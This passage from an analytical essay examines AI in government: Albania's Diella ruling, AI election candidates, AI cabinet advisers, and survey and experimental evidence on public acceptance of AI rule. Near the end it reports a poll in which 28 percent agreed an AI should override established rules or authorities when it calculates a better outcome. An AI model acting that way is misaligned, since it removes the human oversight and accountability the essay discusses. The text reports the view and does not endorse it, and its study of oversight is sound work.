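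The court then set limits on any use of AI in government. It ruled that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power. The official who legally holds a power remains responsible for whatever he or she does through an AI, and can't use the technology as an excuse. According to Radio Nacional (2026), the court also requires a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against discrimination and cyberattacks, and a way to suspend a system if someone might manipulate or compromise its data.

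One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rules. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have examined the appointment itself and struck the provisions down, reasoning that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was merely a political choice or a matter of image.

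The majority's description of Diella fits what is known about its work. But the dissenters' worry is reasonable, because a title with no legal effect can still mislead people about who is responsible. For example, a company that loses a tender may not know whom to challenge if the government attributes the result to a virtual minister.

If Albanian courts follow the majority's limits, letting an AI make a minister's decisions would require a change in the constitution or the law, because no prime minister could transfer a minister's powers by decree. But the limits don't guarantee that the responsible official exercises any judgment, since a minister who signed every recommendation unread would still be accountable for all of them. The power to suspend the AI is also narrower than a power to remove it. The court ties suspension to manipulated or compromised data, but an AI can fail on sound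 data if its objective is wrong.

### AI candidates and their votes

Candidates have promised AI systems more power than governments have given them. In each of the campaigns below, the legal candidate was a person.

| Candidate | Election | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda | Mayor of Tama, Japan, April 2018 | 4,013 | 9.3% |
| AI Steve (Steve Endacott) | British Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | 179 | 0.3% |
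| VIC (Victor Miller) | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, primary, August 2024 | 327 | 3.0% |

Matsuda campaigned in Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with posters of a robot. He promised that an AI would analyze the city's data and estimate the benefits and drawbacks of residents' petitions, though as mayor he would have been free to ignore the analysis. He finished last of three candidates, about 440 votes behind the second.

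AI Steve was an avatar of Steve Endacott, a British businessman. Residents could talk to it at any hour, and it would turn their suggestions into policies. A panel of local people would then score the policies, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament for those that a majority supported, whatever he thought of them. This is closer to direct democracy than to rule by an AI, since residents would have made the decisions.

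VIC came closest to a promise of AI rule. Miller, a library employee, built it on OpenAI's ChatGPT and pledged to let it make all the mayor's decisions while he carried them out. But Wyoming allows only qualified voters to run for office, so Miller himself would have been mayor, and only his promise would have kept him from overruling the chatbot. The city council would also have kept its votes. During the campaign, OpenAI blocked the chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political use, so a company could have removed Cheyenne's decision-maker without the city's agreement.

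An artists' collective and a technology foundation started Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. They trained the AI on the programs of Danish fringe parties since 1970, hoping to represent the roughly 20 percent of citizens who don't vote. But the programs of parties with few supporters are weak evidence of what nonvoters want. The party needed 20,182 signatures to enter that year's parliamentary election. It had collected only about a dozen a few weeks before the vote and never reached the ballot.

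In September 2025, Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party that had won no seats in that summer's elections, announced that an AI would become its leader. The AI would handle internal matters such as dividing the party's resources, and members would remain free to make their own political decisions. In Colombia's congressional elections of March 2026, an AI avatar called Gaitana campaigned for seats reserved for Indigenous peoples. Users of its platform were to debate and vote on proposals, and humans would hold any seats it won and follow the users' decisions.

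The votes are weak evidence of whether people would accept a capable AI ruler, because minor candidates usually lose whatever they propose and nobody who voted for these ones had evidence that the AI was competent. Surveys can measure acceptance more directly. Takahiro Anno, a Japanese AI engineer, ran as himself and had more success. He used AI to gather and summarize voters' opinions, and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025. Voters may have found this use of AI easier to accept because it left the decisions with him, but his own appeal could also explain the result.

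### Advisers to cabinets and an AI with a vote

Several governments have given an AI an advisory role. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, introduced Ion, a system for collecting citizens' opinions from social media and a website, as his honorary adviser. He left office three months later. Ion was meant to report what people wanted, not to judge which policy was best.

In June 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. The system was to analyze decisions as ministers considered them and give technical advice. An advisory member has no vote, so human ministers still make the decisions. But the same system would advise many institutions, so they could make the same mistakes.

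Rama also announced 83 virtual "children" of Diella, one for each Socialist member of parliament. He presented them as assistants that would follow parliamentary sessions and make suggestions, though NOA describes them as replacements for the members.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in October 2025 that an AI called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. SKAI's role is more than advisory, although the fund is a state investment company, not a government. An equal vote is still far from expert rule. It gives up much of the AI's accuracy in return for considerable protection if the AI fails. Suppose an AI that is right 95 percent of the time sits on a board with four people who are each right 60 percent of the time, and all five err independently. Under simple majority rule, the board would be right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if a fifth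 such person had the AI's seat. If the AI always voted for the wrong option, the board would still be right about 48 percent of the time.

### Whether any of these systems has ruled

Under expert rule, an AI's decisions would take effect without anyone else's approval. The argument for it requires evidence that the AI is the most competent decision-maker available. For each system, the table compares what its backers said it would do with who made, or would have made, the binding decisions.

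| System | Role its backers described | Who makes the binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diella | Assess every bid for a public contract | Albanian officials |
| National Artificial Intelligence System | Advise the Emirati cabinet | Ministers |
| SKAI | Vote on a state fund's board | The board, including SKAI |
| Matsuda's AI | Analyze city data and petitions | The mayor and council |
| VIC | Make all the mayor's decisions | Miller, who promised to obey it |
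| AI Steve | Turn residents' ideas into policies | A panel of residents, then Endacott |
| Gaitana | Run a platform for debating proposals | The platform's users, then a human member |
| Leader Lars | Provide the party's program | The party's human members, if elected |

None of these cases meets the conditions. In nearly all of them the AI only advises, which is the lowest degree of delegation, and some of the candidacies were mainly publicity or art. SKAI shares in a decision without controlling it. VIC would have had real power if Miller had won and kept his promise, but he chose it without any test of whether it would run Cheyenne better than he or his rivals could. These cases therefore provide no evidence on whether an AI would govern well, and the failures so far have been failures of people or campaigns.

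An AI can also have influence without an official title. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. One councilman had asked for the draft and submitted it unchanged. The council could have rejected or amended the text, so this was also a human decision, but ChatGPT probably had more effect on that law than Diella has had on any tender.

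How often officials depart from an AI's advice is a better measure of its power than its title. Suppose Diella begins to assess bids and is right 95 percent of the time. In 1,000 tenders, it would recommend the wrong bidder about 50 times. If officials approved all 1,000 recommendations, they would provide no check, and Diella would be deciding the tenders, whatever its legal title. Albania could show whether officials were acting as a check by publishing each recommendation alongside the official's decision and the results of later audits.

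## What surveys show about replacing politicians with AI

AI candidates have won few votes, but some polls suggest that many people would welcome an AI in government. In one survey, about half of Europeans favored giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm. In another survey, of 69 countries, fewer than 4% of people wanted an AI to make community decisions for them. Much of the difference between these results comes from the surveys asking different questions.

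### Seats in parliament for an algorithm

The figure of one half comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*. In January 2021, the Spanish university surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. It asked how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm", which would have access to their data "to maximise your interests". Among Europeans, 16 percent were strongly in favor and 35 percent somewhat in favor.

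IE University announced the result under a headline about Europeans wanting to replace their members of parliament with robots, which is more than respondents had agreed to. An AI with a tenth of the seats couldn't make any decision without human members.

The question was also easy to agree with. Respondents who only wanted a smaller parliament had a reason to say yes. Respondents also had to assume that the algorithm would serve their interests, which supporters of AI rule would need to prove. They couldn't answer "I don't know", although IE University offered that option on several other topics, and 20 percent of Europeans chose it when asked about a tax on technology companies.

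In the same survey, IE University told people that AI is often more accurate than humans, then asked whether they would prefer a human or an AI to decide their welfare payments. Far fewer chose the AI.

| Country | Favor giving some seats to an algorithm | Prefer an AI to decide on their welfare payments |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 41% |
| Italy | 59% | 37% |
| Estonia | 56% | 37% |
| Poland | 55% | 31% |
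| France | 52% | 24% |
| Sweden | 47% | 32% |
| Germany | 46% | 24% |
| Netherlands | 44% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 22% |
| European average | 51% | 30% |
| United States | 40% | 30% |

Some of the 51 percent were probably expressing something other than confidence in AI, since it would be odd to trust an AI to write the welfare laws but not to apply them. However, people may be more cautious about decisions on their own cases.

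The national figures are also imprecise. If the sample was split equally among the countries, each had about 250 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The European average has a margin of about 2 points, which is still too wide to show whether supporters or opponents were in the majority.

### Advising, helping and deciding

In the ninth round of its international survey, Global Dialogues, the research organization Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people how they would most like their community to handle decisions. About half (49.7 percent) chose an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided. Only 3.7 percent chose an AI that decided for them, and 8.4 percent chose a human who decided for them.

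Yet 36.6 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Even if this group included everyone who wanted an AI to decide, about nine in ten of its members wanted some other arrangement. They seem to distinguish competence from authority, much as Estlund does.

Even assuming the AI was more accurate than people, 65.8 percent of participants said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. In every demographic group, at least 45 percent agreed that humans should decide because the decisions affect humans and don't affect the AI.

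Few of these participants wanted a human to decide for them either, so they weren't defending politicians. Among the 12.1 percent who would hand over decisions at all, about three in ten preferred the AI. That is close to the share of Europeans who wanted an AI to decide on their welfare payments, but here it is only about 40 people. The organization recruited participants online, and 67 percent of them were under 35, so the sample isn't representative of the world's population.

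Two publications describe a 58 percent figure from the same survey program differently. CleanTechnica's *study suggests people trust ai more that government and social media* (2026) reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, while 37 percent think AI could make better decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58 percent think AI could make better decisions than local representatives. CleanTechnica's version is more likely to be right, because several other Collective Intelligence Project publications also put the share who think AI could make better decisions at 37 or 38 percent.

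Agnew, the organization's research director, reports that more participants distrusted AI companies (36.9 percent) than AI chatbots (15.5 percent). Someone who finds a chatbot helpful may still object to being governed by a system that one of those companies can change.

National samples show a similar drop in support when AI replaces people. For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked people in Britain and Japan in November 2024 to rate their support for two uses of AI from 1 (none at all) to 5 (complete).

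| Use of AI | Britain (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest rating to AI or robots making decisions, and almost half did so even for AI that only helped. In the IE University survey, 31 percent of British respondents had favored giving seats to an algorithm. The mention of robots may have put some people off, but the question also left out the IE survey's promise of fewer politicians and an algorithm that served respondents' interests.

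People seem more willing to give an AI a minority share of power. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which more than 60 percent of participants would approve of giving politicians 75 percent of the weight in a decision and an AI 25 percent. If those weights were votes, the AI would need the support of more than a third of the politicians to pass a proposal.

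### Experiments that vary who decides

Experimenters can test whether people object to a decision's content or to an AI making it by describing the same decision to everyone and randomly varying who or what makes it. Polls can't separate these objections. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an early German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020).

In April 2019, Starke and Lünich showed 572 people the same division of the European Union's budget. They told some that politicians would decide the budget alone, others that an AI would decide it alone, and the rest that an AI would propose a budget for politicians to pass. Respondents then rated the process and the result on five-point scales. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those for politicians alone.

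| What respondents rated | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians approve |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' opportunity to take part | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Likelihood of achieving the budget's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

When the AI decided alone, all the differences were statistically significant. When politicians had to approve its proposal, only the lower rating for participation was significant. Respondents thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals if an AI had decided it alone, so they also doubted the quality of the decision.

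Human approval therefore removed most of the objection, but respondents were judging only a description of that approval. The studies of judges and doctors show that people who can overrule an AI may do little to improve its decisions. A government could gain public acceptance by having politicians sign off on an AI's budget, even if the politicians never found a mistake in it.

The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, 59 percent had a university-level education, and they answered before modern chatbots existed. But later British research points the same way. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in which people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to have an advisory role. Respondents thought AI contributed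 more to the results of government than to participation or fair procedure, and considered it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content.

Opinions also depend on which human the AI would replace. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 whether an AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully describe Powell as either president's appointee.

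Support for the AI was higher when people heard that the other party's president had appointed Powell, even though the AI's competence did not differ between the groups. The researchers estimate that coming to see Powell as the other side's appointee raised support by over 45 percent. That figure applies only to people whose view of Powell changed because of the information, so it isn't the share of Americans who want an AI to set interest rates.

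None of these experiments measured whether people would accept an AI's decision after losing a political dispute. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) studied how people react to unfavorable decisions, but used AI as an aid. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed them with predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, and using the display made them see those decisions as more legitimate. They may have responded to other people's stories rather than to the AI, so the result can't show how residents would react if an AI ruler refused their district a flood barrier.

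### Who is more favorable

Young adults are usually more open to AI in politics. In the IE University survey, over 60 percent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 favored giving seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 opposed it. In the British and Japanese surveys, support for AI taking decisions was roughly 0.4 points lower on the five-point scale among people 40 years older. Women were also more skeptical than men, although in Britain differences in general attitudes to AI explained most of that gap.

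British graduates were more favorable than non-graduates to AI helping members of parliament, but less favorable to AI replacing them.

Differences between countries can be larger than those between age groups. Support for giving seats to an algorithm was 75 percent in China and 40 percent in the United States. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also cites a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found a divide between East and West in attitudes to AI in decision-making. The reasons for these differences are less clear. In Britain, people on the political right were more favorable to AI making decisions, while in Japan ideology made no significant difference.

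In a 2023 German study cited by Pickering and colleagues, König found that people with populist views were more skeptical of AI in politics. He also found less support for it among people who wanted citizens to participate in government, and more among those who valued efficient results over deliberation. The Loop's *chatbot politicians* argues, however, that the case for AI politicians is itself populist, because backers of AI politicians contrast an impartial machine that serves the people with a corrupt elite.

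### Whether support has grown as AI improved

In IE University's 2019 survey of 2,500 adults, a quarter of Europeans favored letting an AI make policy decisions instead of politicians, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Two years later, 51 percent favored giving an AI some of the seats in a smaller parliament. The two figures are not directly comparable because the surveys asked different questions.

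The Global Dialogues repeat the same statement in each round, so they are a better guide to changes in opinion. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that between March and August 2025, slightly more people in each round agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. The increase does not seem to have continued. The organization's published figures are 37 percent, 38 percent and, in the ninth round, 36.6 percent. Each round surveyed about 1,000 people, so these differences are well within the margin of error.

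AI systems improved a great deal in that time, as the forecasting tests show, so better performance alone may not win much more support. But participants may not have known about the improvement, or may have been thinking of their own chatbots. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that the AI candidate for mayor of Tama won 516 votes in 2022, about an eighth as many as in 2018. One candidate's results are weak evidence of a trend.

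### Preference, protest or a quick answer

People who support AI rule in these polls may really prefer it, may be protesting against politicians, or may be giving a quick answer to a question they had never considered. Each explanation fits some of the evidence.

Support for replacing politicians with AI seems to depend partly on people's opinions of AI, and not only on a wish to protest against politicians. Pickering and colleagues found that people who thought AI was beneficial, or knew how it could help them, were more willing to let it make decisions, while people who feared it were less willing. Across the nine European countries in the IE University figures, support for giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm correlates at 0.83 with support for AI decisions on welfare payments. Countries therefore seem to differ in their general openness to AI decisions, as well as in how they feel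 about their parliaments.

But a general openness to AI doesn't explain why support for the algorithm in parliament was about 20 points higher than support for AI decisions on welfare. Part of that gap may be protest. Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) reports that Oscar Jonsson, who directed the IE University research, attributed the result to a long decline in belief in democracy and a widespread sense that politics is getting worse. Europeans in the survey also ranked ending corruption as the most important step toward restoring their belief in democracy. The Federal Reserve experiment is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed only what people heard about the incumbent.

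Anxiety can have a similar effect. *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders* reports experiments in which people who were anxious about the state of the world saw artificial agents as a reliable replacement for human leaders. The political scientist Robert Wyllie, quoted in The Washington Times (2025) about an American poll on handing government decisions to AI, said that young people tend to be pessimistic about technology, so those who favored the idea weren't necessarily enthusiastic about AI. At least six in ten respondents in that poll opposed the idea.

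Some evidence also counts against the protest explanation. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI take decisions, and in Britain, trust made no significant difference. If distrust drove support for AI rule, people who trusted the government less should be more supportive. Perhaps people who distrust government in general expect it to misuse an AI, whereas people who dislike one particular official see the AI as a way around that official. That would fit both König's result on populists and the Federal Reserve experiment.

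Some respondents probably had no real opinion. Suppose that 40 percent of people in the IE University survey picked one of the four answers at random. Half of them would appear to be in favor, which would pull every country's figure toward 50 percent. Support among people with a real opinion would then be about 18 percent in Britain instead of 31, and about 77 percent in Spain instead of 66. Random answers can make a continent look evenly divided, but they can't explain the 35-point difference between Britain and Spain.

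Pickering and colleagues left out people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, so their averages describe only people willing to give an opinion. A deliberative poll, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before answering, can get closer to considered views. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes one such poll, which its organizers held because they thought too little was known about citizens' considered views on algorithmic decisions.

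In most of these samples, between a quarter and two fifths of people probably think an AI could make some government decisions better than the people who make them now, but very few of them want it to rule. Larger figures seem to depend on dislike of politicians or on wording that obscures what people would lose by giving up their vote. Nearly half the participants in the ninth Global Dialogue said a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. An AI that took over the decisions would make that problem worse for them.

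### Whether people would keep a veto and use it well

Support for AI rule is not evidence that an AI would rule well, because the participants who thought AI could decide better than their representatives hadn't compared the two on scored questions, and many may have relied on the same impressions of the same few chatbots. This support also doesn't authorize a government to hand over power, because respondents weren't approving a particular system on known terms.

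Opinion surveys help predict what people would do with a human veto. The two thirds who would never let an AI decide the rules everyone lives under would presumably want to keep the veto. But *Democracy and AI* reports that in an earlier Global Dialogue, 28 percent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. If a majority came to share that view, voters could give up the veto before anyone had shown that the AI was safe without it.

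People might also use the veto badly. Pickering and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make even small mistakes, even if its overall record is good. Residents with this tendency could dismiss a sound AI after one poor river forecast and risk replacing it with a faulty one.

Partisanship could make objections less informative. In the veto model, reviewers block half of failed decisions and a tenth of sound ones. Suppose they also blocked 30 percent of the decisions they would otherwise approve, whether sound or not, because they associated the AI with a rival party. They would then block 65 percent of failed decisions and 37 percent of sound ones. At the original stakes, the veto would be worth having only if the AI failed in more than about 1 in 1,800 decisions, instead of 1 in 5,000.

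The Federal Reserve experiment also suggests a reason to make any handover to an AI reversible. Someone who prefers an AI to the other party's appointee may want a person back in charge once her own party wins. If the handover were permanent, she could no longer vote for that.
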